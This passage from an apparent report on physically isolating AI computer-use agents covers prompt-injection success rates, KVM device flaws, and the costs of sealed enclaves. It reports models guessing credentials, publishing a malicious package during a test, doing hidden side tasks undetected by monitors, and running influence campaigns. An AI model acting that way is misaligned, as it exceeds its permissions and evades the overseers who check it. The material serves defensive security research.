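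Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports a test of how often such attacks work. The attacker was Shade, a Gray Swan program that adapts its injections to the model's responses. It was first optimised against 14 computer-use scenarios, then had 200 attempts at each. The results below are for models using extended thinking, in which a model reasons in writing before it acts. The probes in the last column check incoming content for injected instructions as an extra safeguard.

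| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 0.18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 1.93% |

Only two of the 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. One of those worked on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a safety filter blocks a request. Anthropic considers the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 too small to distinguish from noise. Extended thinking made a larger difference. Without it, the success rate against Opus 5 was 3.57%.

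Even 0.07% is a problem when an attacker can reach many agents at once. If 10,000 agents each read one malicious page, about seven would obey it at that rate. The test favored the attacker, since real attackers rarely know the exact system they face and repeated attempts may expose them. But Shade may not be the strongest possible attacker. Gray Swan has built a better version for coding tasks, which raised the success rate against Opus 5 on those tasks from 2.68% to 90.93%. A similar improvement for computer use could raise success rates far above the figures in the table.

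The screen was also Fable 5.1's weakest point in a benchmark that Gray Swan assembled from 1,804 attacks by human competitors. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and never when the model was calling other software tools. Across all tasks they succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer.

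*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one of Gray Swan's public competitions, in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 such attacks on 13 models. In the eight computer-use scenarios, competitors could place text in the sidebars and advertisements of mock web pages, and 3.13% of attempts succeeded. The rate was 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because competitors could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for.

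Models have improved quickly since then. VentureBeat reports that an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or 57.1% with safeguards on. Those percentages are probably shares of scenarios, since 11 and 8 out of 14 would produce them. The equivalent figure for Fable 5.1 is 14%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Anthropic released the newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

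Injections can also be images. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed specially computed image patches on the screens of open computer-use agents, and 20.3% of 600 cases ended with a real effect on the computer. A video converter might alter the pixels enough to disrupt such a patch, but it would leave ordinary text intact. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports that earlier image attacks worked poorly on commercial models and introduces one that gets these models to produce exact harmful outputs.

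Telling the model to be careful helps very little. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested an agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on 234 pages with malicious pop-ups. The agent fell for the pop-up with its first click on 71.8% of pages. With warnings in its instructions, the rate was between 62.4% and 75.6%. Four purpose-built defences cut it to between 0% and 7.3%, but the defences tested worked less well on attack pages that the researchers designed themselves.

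Filtering out odd-looking content would not be reliable either. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that all five phone agents it tested were vulnerable, and that more realistic-looking injections were not predictably more or less successful. The test covered only one step from one screenshot, so it does not show how much harm would have followed.

All these defences are software, as is the model's own training. The physical alternative is to keep strangers' content off the target, which rules out email, most websites and even suppliers' invoices.

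### Valid keystrokes that do harm

An agent that has followed an injected instruction, or made a mistake, acts through ordinary keystrokes and clicks. These can delete, send or install anything the account on the target permits, and a guard that checks only their format will let them through.

Sometimes the user wants to cause harm. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, 112 harmful computer-use tasks in areas such as surveillance and spreading harmful content. Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products, the model refused 85.7% of them. A KVM link would transmit the model's actions on the rest just as it would for any other task.

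The standard defence is least privilege, which means giving an account only the permissions its task requires. An agent that enters invoices could have an account that can add records but can't delete them, install programs or open the payroll files. The agent could still enter a wrong amount.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why the operating system should enforce these limits on coding agents. The agent's software can inspect a command before running it, but once the command starts another program, the software can't monitor or control what that program does. Similarly, a control machine on a KVM link can record a typed command but can't supervise the program that the command starts on the target.

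NVIDIA recommends several restrictions that would apply equally well to a target machine.

- The agent's programs can connect only to known addresses.
- They can write files only in the folder set aside for the task, and never to configuration files, which could change how the computer behaves long after the task ends.
- The account starts with no passwords or keys. A separate service supplies short-lived ones for the current task.
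- The owner regularly wipes the environment and starts again, so that old secrets and files don't accumulate.

Passwords on the target need to be strong as well as few in number. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic discovered that some computer-use exercises had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and that the guessing had spread to other exercises. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from later training, but an agent might still try an obvious administrator password if it can't finish a job with its own account.

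A developer can also check an agent's outgoing actions. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines its injection probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. In 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, 2.64% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards and none did in auto mode. That result is encouraging, but the test was less demanding than the Shade test because the attackers had developed their injections against an older model and did not adapt them to Fable 5.1.

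Both the classifier and the account's permissions are software, and a flaw in the target's kernel could give the agent full control of the target. The hardware still helps in that case, because the target has no network connection and the agent would control only the computer it was already using. A backup on a disconnected drive physically protects data from deletion but doesn't prevent the agent from sending secrets to the screen.

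### Software that reads the other side's data

The sender on a one-way link chooses the data that software on the receiving side has to interpret. On the control machine, the picture passes through the converter's firmware, a USB driver, often an image decoder, and then the agent's software. A flaw in any of them could give a hostile target control of the machine that holds the credentials for the model.

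The target's input is simpler to handle than the control machine's. Keyboard reports are so small and uniform that the code that reads them can be short, whereas a video signal comes with information about its format, which the converter has to interpret along with the picture. A compromise of the control machine would usually also do more harm.

A KVM link also gives attackers feedback that they would not get through a single data diode. If malware on the target sends a malformed picture and the agent keeps typing normally, the attacker can infer that the attempt probably failed.

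AI models are also getting better at finding these flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on an evaluation named after OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that finds bugs in open-source programs by feeding them malformed data. An agent in a sealed enclave could look for similar flaws in the programs that read its outgoing transcripts.

Designers can reduce the exposure by accepting only uncompressed pictures of a fixed size, writing the decoder in a language that prevents common memory errors, and running it where it has no access to credentials. Most of these measures are themselves software, but hardware can check the data's format, as the NCSC recommends for untrusted imports, and the decoder can run on a separate computer.

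### Disclosed flaws in KVM devices

The device in the middle can have flaws too. Eclypsium's *Your KVM is the Weak Link* describes nine vulnerabilities in four inexpensive IP KVMs. The Hacker News (2026) reported the vulnerabilities in March. The table gives each flaw's severity on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10.

| Product | Class of flaw | Severity | Patch status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angeet ES3 | Accepts files without a login | 9.8 | No fix at disclosure |
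| Angeet ES3 | Runs commands hidden in user input | 8.8 | No fix at disclosure |
| GL-iNet Comet | Gives full control through an internal serial port without a password | 7.6 | Fixed in April 2026 |
| GL-iNet Comet | Doesn't limit password guesses | 5.3 | Fixed in a beta release |
| GL-iNet Comet | Doesn't properly verify firmware | 4.2 | Fixed in April 2026 |
| GL-iNet Comet | Doesn't verify the cloud service during set-up | 3.1 | Fixed in a beta release |
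| JetKVM | Doesn't limit password guesses | 7.3 | Fixed |
| JetKVM | Doesn't properly verify updates | 6.7 | Fixed |
| Sipeed NanoKVM | Exposes Wi-Fi settings without a login | 5.4 | Fixed |

Eclypsium listed the serial-port and firmware flaws in the Comet as unfixed, but GL.iNet announced a version that corrects both in *Security Advisories (Vulnerabilities and CVEs) April 15 2026* (2026). The severity scores are only a rough guide, since the official record of the Comet's password-guessing flaw, MITRE's *GL-iNet Comet (GL-RM1) KVM insufficient login rate-limiting* (2026), rates it 7.5 instead of 5.3.

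These elementary mistakes are serious because whoever controls the device also controls the keyboard and mouse of every connected computer and can see its screen. Security software on those computers can't inspect the device, so an attacker can hide there and reinfect a computer after its owner has cleaned it. Eclypsium also found that the number of these devices directly reachable from the internet grew from 404 in June 2025 to 1,611 in January 2026.

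Eight of the nine flaws depend on the device's network features, and the ninth, in the Comet's serial port, requires physical access. A simple USB device without a network connection, such as Bigham's microcontroller, would avoid most of this exposure. It could still have flaws of its own, and the nine disclosures provide little evidence about attacks from the target through the video cable.

The usual remedies are software updates, strong passwords and a separate management network. The physical remedy is to choose hardware without a network connection.

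### Supply chain, maintenance and wiring

An attacker who tampers with equipment before delivery doesn't need to find a flaw in it. Eclypsium found that three of the four products did not check a digital signature on their firmware. The Comet and JetKVM compared the firmware file with a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. A hash can reveal a damaged download, but anyone who alters the file can calculate a matching one. Creating a valid signature also requires the manufacturer's secret key. JetKVM has since added signature checks.

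A signature doesn't help when the manufacturer is dishonest or an attacker has stolen its key. The SANS Internet Storm Center advises buyers never to deploy a device from a vendor they don't trust. Buyers can also open a sample of the devices and look for unexpected parts, as someone must have done to find the NanoKVM's microphone.

Software updates are another route in, since a malicious package would enter a sealed enclave through the inward diode along with the legitimate ones. Claude Mythos 5 published such a package during one of the tests at Irregular, so an AI agent can be the source of this kind of attack as well as its victim. Owners usually check signatures and scan packages, both of which rely on software.

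Maintenance can briefly undo an otherwise sound boundary. A technician who connects a laptop to update the converter's firmware may link the converter to the last network the laptop used. Replacing a cheap device is safer than updating it in place, provided the replacement comes from a trustworthy source.

Wiring mistakes are easier to make when several computers share a rack. If someone plugs the video cable into one machine and the keyboard cable into another, the agent will see the first and type into the second. HIDAgent's calibration should catch this, because the pointer on the screen would not move. A forgotten network cable is harder to notice because everything appears to work.

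In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that it first searched the test runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. That search missed other runs that also had access, including the one with the fourth incident. This suggests that records are not enough, and that the owner of a one-way system should trace the cables and try to send data in the forbidden direction before each important test.

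Somebody may also add a cable on purpose. The FBI visited Geerling after he reviewed the NanoKVM, which hackers had apparently sent to US workers to get into corporate networks. A similar device on the target machine would give an outsider access to the agent's keyboard and screen. The main defences are locked cabinets, tamper-evident seals and regular inspections.

### People who read the results

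Even in a sealed enclave, somebody eventually reads the agent's output and acts on it. That person can carry out a harmful instruction that the agent could not have sent out over any cable, such as a recommendation to run a program.

Readers may see no sign that anything is wrong. In most scenarios of the Gray Swan competition, an attack counted only if the agent caused the harm and then gave the user a final answer that concealed it, and 8,648 attempts met the criteria. A full record of the agent's actions would contain evidence of the attack, but Dziemian and colleagues observe that such records are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively.

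Long before computer-use agents existed, philosophers and computer scientists worried that an AI could influence the people observing it. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggested developing advanced AI inside a simulated world from which no information could leak. He recognised that a completely sealed world would defeat the purpose, because even observing the system lets information out, and a sufficiently intelligent system could use that information to influence the observer. He therefore also wanted to limit what the AI could learn about the outside world. This is hard to do with language models, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing.

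In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012) considered an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. They discussed physical isolation but paid as much attention to the risk that the oracle might manipulate the people questioning it. Their suggestions included restricting the form of its answers and resetting it between questions so that it could not build up influence over a long conversation. They concluded that an oracle would probably be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

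In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy treated containment as an engineering problem and asked what a container would need for researchers to safely test an AI with unknown abilities and motives. The AI might tamper with the test, copy itself onto the internet or persuade its developers to do something dangerous. The three researchers' 2017 containment guidelines also covered this kind of social engineering.

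Much of this literature offers arguments but no measurements. Its best-known demonstration is an informal game from 2002, in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI over text chat and twice persuaded another person to release him. He never published the conversations, so readers cannot judge what the games show about AI.

Evidence on current models is also incomplete. In an Anthropic test, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training ran simulated influence campaigns on social media and scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios. Claude played the people being targeted, so Anthropic considers the result inconclusive about real people.

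The early recommendations still suit a sealed evaluation. A pass-or-fail result gives the agent little means of persuading a reader. The person who reads longer output should not be able to change the wiring or connect the enclave, and a second person should approve anything that leaves. These defences rely on people following rules, and people may become careless when every result looks harmless.

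Laboratories can't read millions of transcripts by hand, so they use AI monitors, which makes the boundary depend on software again. The agent's text could contain a prompt injection aimed at the monitor reading it. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing a hidden side task without detection. An outward diode would deliver the model's transcripts intact, but a monitor might still miss what the model had done.

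## What hardware isolation costs in capability, time and money

An agent on a KVM link can see only the target's screen, and an agent in a sealed enclave has no internet access. Both arrangements also need physical computers that somebody has to buy, reset and update. Better models have made seeing only the screen much less of a handicap, but they do little to make up for the lack of internet access or to reduce the expense and work of running the hardware.

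### Seeing only the screen

A KVM link gives an agent only a picture of the target's screen. Software running on the target can usually provide more. Most operating systems have an accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, fields and text on the screen that exists mainly for screen readers, and a browser can supply a web page's code.

Agents now perform well without an accessibility tree or the ability to run code. On OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of the OSWorld benchmark, the human reference score is 72.4%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026, using neither. The best model under the same conditions scored 43.9% in July 2025. The top entry, which could also run code, scored 90.2%, but it is a different system, so code may not explain the whole difference.

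Adding the accessibility tree to screenshots does not reliably help agents. *EngiWorld* (2026) tested this on 100 tasks in engineering software. Kimi K3's score rose, Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell slightly, from 29.8 to 29.1. One likely reason is that the trees are incomplete. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) found that about 43% of the interface elements that needed a description had none, and that 73% of the input controls lacked one. Trees can also be out of date or misleading, according to *Tactile* (2026). *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers desktops, phones and websites, uses screenshots alone for its main results because many applications do not supply clean structured data.

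Losing direct access to commands matters more, though the evidence is mixed. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave screen-only and command-line agents the same 440 desktop tasks. The best screen-only agent completed 59.1%. The best command-line agent completed 48.2%, mostly because the commands supplied for each application did not cover everything the tasks required. After the researchers added the missing commands, it completed 69.3%. That figure is an upper limit, because they used the scoring checks to identify them. The command-line agents also could not write their own programs to change files, so the test does not show what unrestricted scripting would achieve.

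*CUA-Universe* (2026) tested a model trained to use both a screen and a command line. With both, it solved 41 more of 244 OSWorld tasks than with the screen alone, a gain of about 17 percentage points. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, found a much smaller gap. They gave recent Gemini Flash models the same operations through a screen and through text commands in four kinds of task, such as navigating a 3D building. The scores differed by at most four points, and the models did better with the screen in two of the four. They also report that the gap has narrowed over successive generations of Claude.

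An agent on a KVM link can still use the command line, but only by opening a terminal window on the target, typing commands and reading the results from the screen. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces a harder successor to the OSWorld benchmark, the agents saw only screenshots, yet terminal commands made up 24.7% of their actions. Epoch AI, a research group, warns that differences in scores on the original OSWorld may reflect skill with the terminal and Python more than skill with graphical interfaces. The group also found serious errors in about 10% of the original benchmark's tasks.

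The new benchmark has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In June 2026 the best agent fully completed 20.6% of them and scored 54.8% with partial credit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% with partial credit on the tasks that work without the internet. Steel.dev, which keeps a table of published results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% fully completed, though Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading.

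People completed every task while checking the benchmark, so agents still fall short of human performance. But *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the failures it observed mainly to forgotten constraints, missed information and skipped checks. A richer view of the screen would probably fix few of these failures.

### Acting only by keyboard and mouse

Suppose a task takes 50 actions, such as copying fields from one form to another. Assume that each action takes half a second to send, the screen needs one second to settle, capturing it takes half a second, and the model takes six seconds to choose the next action. The total is

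$$50 \times (0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 6) = 400\ \text{seconds}.$$

If the agent can run a script on the target directly, it might spend 20 seconds writing the script, 2 seconds running it and 6 seconds reading the result, or 28 seconds in all. Over a KVM link, it would have to type the script. Typing 1,500 characters takes 30 seconds at the default speed of *serial-hid-kvm*, 50 characters a second. The agent can also plan several actions in each call to the model. At five actions per call, a task of 50 actions takes ten rounds of 10 seconds each, or 100 seconds.

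| Method | Time for the task |
|---|---|
| One action per model call | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| Five actions per model call | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Script typed over the KVM link | 1 minute |
| Script run directly | 28 seconds |

These figures overstate the advantage of the faster methods, because many tasks do not suit a script and a plan of five actions can fail at the second action. Measured differences are smaller. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) limited GPT-6 Astra to one action per call at its highest reasoning setting. Its average time on a set of OSWorld tasks rose from 127 to 183 seconds, while its score stayed at 91.6%.

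In the test by Zhou and colleagues, the three models that used both interfaces took 18% to 79% longer through the screen. *OpenComputer* (2026) found a wider gap on 343 tasks. The command-line agent averaged 141 seconds, compared with 288 and 622 seconds for two screen agents, though the screen agents passed more tasks.

The KVM hardware adds little delay. Ordinary benchmark software takes two to three seconds to perform an action and return a screenshot, including a deliberate two-second pause. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that responds in 2 to 28 milliseconds, but GPT-6 Astra's average time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds because it received some screenshots before the application had reacted and had to request new ones. A video converter that needs half a second would therefore barely slow an agent down.

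Screen-only agents can also work faster than people. GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task in a simulation by OpenAI. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues on 52 of the tasks, it took 15 to 21 minutes at its two highest settings. Both are well under the human median of 1.6 hours, but the agent often left part of the task undone.

### Moving files and long texts

The control machine can type a stored document without the model generating every character, but typing is still slow. At 50 characters a second, a 100-page report of 250,000 characters takes about 83 minutes, and a five-megabyte photograph, converted to text so that it can be typed, would take about 37 hours. In practice, staff have to load large files onto the target from a disc or through an inward diode.

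Getting text out is quicker but less reliable. If the screen shows one page at a time, the agent needs 100 screenshots to read the same report, which takes about 13 minutes at eight seconds each. A single misread digit could spoil a table of figures, so results that must be exact should leave as files, through whatever review the owner requires.

Restricting an agent to the screen reduces its success most on tasks that combine many items. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compared agents on 45 phone tasks chosen to favour the command line. On tasks that required totals or rankings, the command-line agents' success rate was about 52 percentage points higher than the screen agents'. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the interface, because the command-line agents used leading models such as Claude Opus 4.7, while the screen agents used open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

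An agent on a KVM link can avoid some of this work by letting the target do the calculation. For example, the agent can total 10,000 spreadsheet rows by typing one formula and reading one number.

### Losing the live internet

Many computer tasks do not need the internet. Three reviewers working for Aggarwal and colleagues examined all 369 OSWorld tasks and agreed that 295 of them, or 80%, could run without a live public service. Some of those tasks still download fixed files during set-up, which the owner of a sealed system would have to load in advance. The remaining tasks need a substitute for the live service.

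| Work that fails | Possible substitute | What the substitute lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Web research | Saved copies of selected pages | Anything new, and anything nobody thought to save |
| Installing packages | A mirror, which is a local copy of a package registry | Packages left out of the copy and the latest security fixes |
| Cloud services such as email and banking | Imitation services inside the boundary | Real customers and unplanned changes |
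| Calls to a remote model | A model on local hardware | The strongest closed models, unless the owner has their weights |

Imitation services can be quite realistic. *OSWorld 2.0* includes 31 imitation websites, among them an email inbox, a bank and a team chat, all filled with consistent records for an invented user. New messages can arrive while the agent works and change what it has to do. Building a comparable copy of one company's systems would be a substantial project.

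Replacing a remote model with one that runs offline is harder. Yutori lists MiniMax M3, an open-weight model that can run without an internet connection, at 75.2% on OSWorld-Verified, slightly above the human reference. But it fully completed only 4.6% of the longer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, compared with 20.6% for the best closed model at the time. Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model, matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 89.6% in one comparison by Aggarwal and colleagues, but took 4.4 times as long per task. A laboratory testing its own model does not have this problem, because it already has the weights.

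### What a sealed evaluation measures

Removing internet access makes a test easier to repeat. Live websites change, block automated visitors or go offline, so two models tested a month apart may face different tasks. XLANG Lab, which maintains the OSWorld benchmark, corrected more than 300 problems in the original version, some caused by changes to websites.

A sealed test also measures only what a model can do with the materials its testers supplied, not whether it could have found them. A model that cannot write its own exploit but can adapt a published one, as OpenAI's agents did in July, might fail a sealed test and still be dangerous on the open internet.

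The testers can reduce this problem by loading public vulnerability databases and common hacking tools into the enclave. They should also give the model a command line there, because a test limited to a KVM link could underestimate a model that works mainly by writing code. The software that connects a model to the computer can also change the result. Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna scored 61.8% on OSWorld tasks through one such program and 75.6% through another at the same reasoning setting.

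For these reasons, a low score in a sealed test is weak evidence that a model is safe to connect to the internet. A high score is more informative, because the model succeeded without outside help.

### Isolation choices for coding agents

*Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, November 2026) compares ways for a small research group to isolate coding agents. KVM here is the Linux hypervisor. The comparison includes a separate physical machine but not one-way hardware. The table summarizes its main points.

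| Choice | What separates the agent from the owner's system | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate physical machine | Hardware | No route from a virtual machine to its host, and full speed | A whole computer for the agent, which the owner must repair from outside |
| Separate Linux account | File permissions | Very little set-up | Shared kernel, and the agent cannot install system software |
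| Container (Docker or Podman) | Kernel features that isolate processes | Light and familiar | Shared kernel, and careless settings can expose the host |
| Virtual machine | A separate kernel and virtual hardware | A full desktop that the owner can easily replace | Memory, maintenance and trust in the hypervisor |

Nagashima chose virtual machines, which let one computer serve several projects with little loss of speed. In one study the paper cites, the Linux kernel compiled in a virtual machine at 95.9% of the bare-hardware speed. The paper calls a separate physical machine a credible choice when spare hardware is available, but notes that it doesn't limit what the agent does over the network or protect passwords the agent already holds. A KVM link to a target with no network connection would address the first weakness.

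Nagashima's comparison is based on reasoning and the author's own projects. Nagashima leaves measurements of set-up, recovery and speed to future work, so the comparison is useful as a list of trade-offs but not as a ranking.

### Running many machines

The clearest advantage of virtual machines is scale. Agent Sandbox's *Computer Use* describes software that gives each agent its own virtual desktop on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many computers. XLANG Lab moved OSWorld to rented cloud machines so that 50 copies of the test environment could run at once.

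If each OSWorld 2.0 task takes an agent 20 minutes, running all 108 tasks would take 36 hours on one physical target computer and one hour on 50. Fifty computers at an assumed $500 each would cost $25,000, and links like HIDAgent's, at under $30 each, would add less than $1,500. A laboratory could afford this, even with a commercial diode that may cost over $100,000.

Training and large test programmes are harder to run on a fixed set of physical machines. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after the July incident. If each had taken ten minutes, 50 machines would have needed almost three weeks to run them all. A developer using virtual machines can rent a thousand more for one afternoon.

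Resetting a physical computer between tasks also takes longer than resetting a virtual machine, which can discard its changed disk and start from a clean copy. The agent may have compromised the physical computer's operating system, so the owner has to restore the disk from outside it. Copying a 100-gigabyte disk image at 200 megabytes a second takes more than eight minutes. That is tolerable after a long task, but GPT-6 Astra finishes an average OSWorld task in about 90 seconds, so the machine would spend most of its time on resets.

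This routine does make updates easier, because if staff restore every target from one master image, they only have to update that image. The other machines in a sealed enclave are harder to maintain, because an inward diode prevents them from requesting updates or reporting failed installations. Staff therefore have to test complete sets of updates on a matching system outside before sending them in. Until the updates arrive, the enclave keeps flaws that attackers may already know about.

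Reviewers are probably the largest recurring expense. In the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra at its high reasoning setting generated about 14,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 words, for each OSWorld 2.0 task. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 40 minutes to get through that, while the agent completed the task in 15. Reading the output of all 108 tasks would take one reviewer nearly two working weeks. A laboratory could reduce this expense by having people review only a sample and leaving the rest to AI monitors.

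No published study appears to have measured what it costs to maintain an agent's systems through a diode or to employ people to review its transfers. The estimates here show which costs are likely to be largest, but they don't predict how much a real installation would cost.

### Which uses can bear the cost

Hardware isolation best suits tests of dangerous capabilities, because they involve far fewer runs than training, the laboratory has the model's weights, and an escape could do serious harm. The need for strong isolation is also growing. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. Expert testers found that, without its usual safeguards, the model could write exploits that gain higher privileges on well-protected operating systems, which software sandboxes depend on.

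Hardware isolation is also practical for classified and industrial networks, many of which already have diodes, transfer procedures and reviewers. Their staff already work without the internet, so an isolated agent has access to nearly everything they do. The main new expense is hardware powerful enough to run a good model inside the boundary.

One-way hardware isolation is impractical for everyday office agents. OpenAI suggests using GPT-6 Astra to fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar, and most of that work needs live services. Human review is also too expensive relative to the price of these agents. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed OSWorld tasks for about 11 cents each, while one minute of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour costs 50 cents. An ordinary virtual machine, restricted accounts and a short list of permitted websites are more realistic for this work.

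Even where isolation is justified, its users may bypass it. An engineer who has waited two days for a missing package may bring it in on a USB drive or briefly connect a phone. Convenience also weakens isolation, though more mildly, in the design Nagashima describes. The virtual machine shares a clipboard with its host because this is convenient, although it can expose whatever the user has copied. Internet access is also on by default so that agents can obtain software and data. By this argument, a moderate sandbox protects more than a strict one that people bypass.

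Defenders of strict isolation can reply that much of the temptation comes from slow transfers, which the owner can speed up with a well-stocked mirror and daily deliveries of new packages. Bypassing hardware also requires someone in the room to connect something, which is harder to hide than changing a setting. The clipboard example doesn't show how people would treat a dangerous model, because Nagashima designed the system for research projects in which keeping the source code secret is not a priority.

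The reply is convincing for a short test by a small team that knows why the boundary exists. It is much weaker for a system that hundreds of employees use every day, because one impatient person can undo the boundary by connecting a cable across it.
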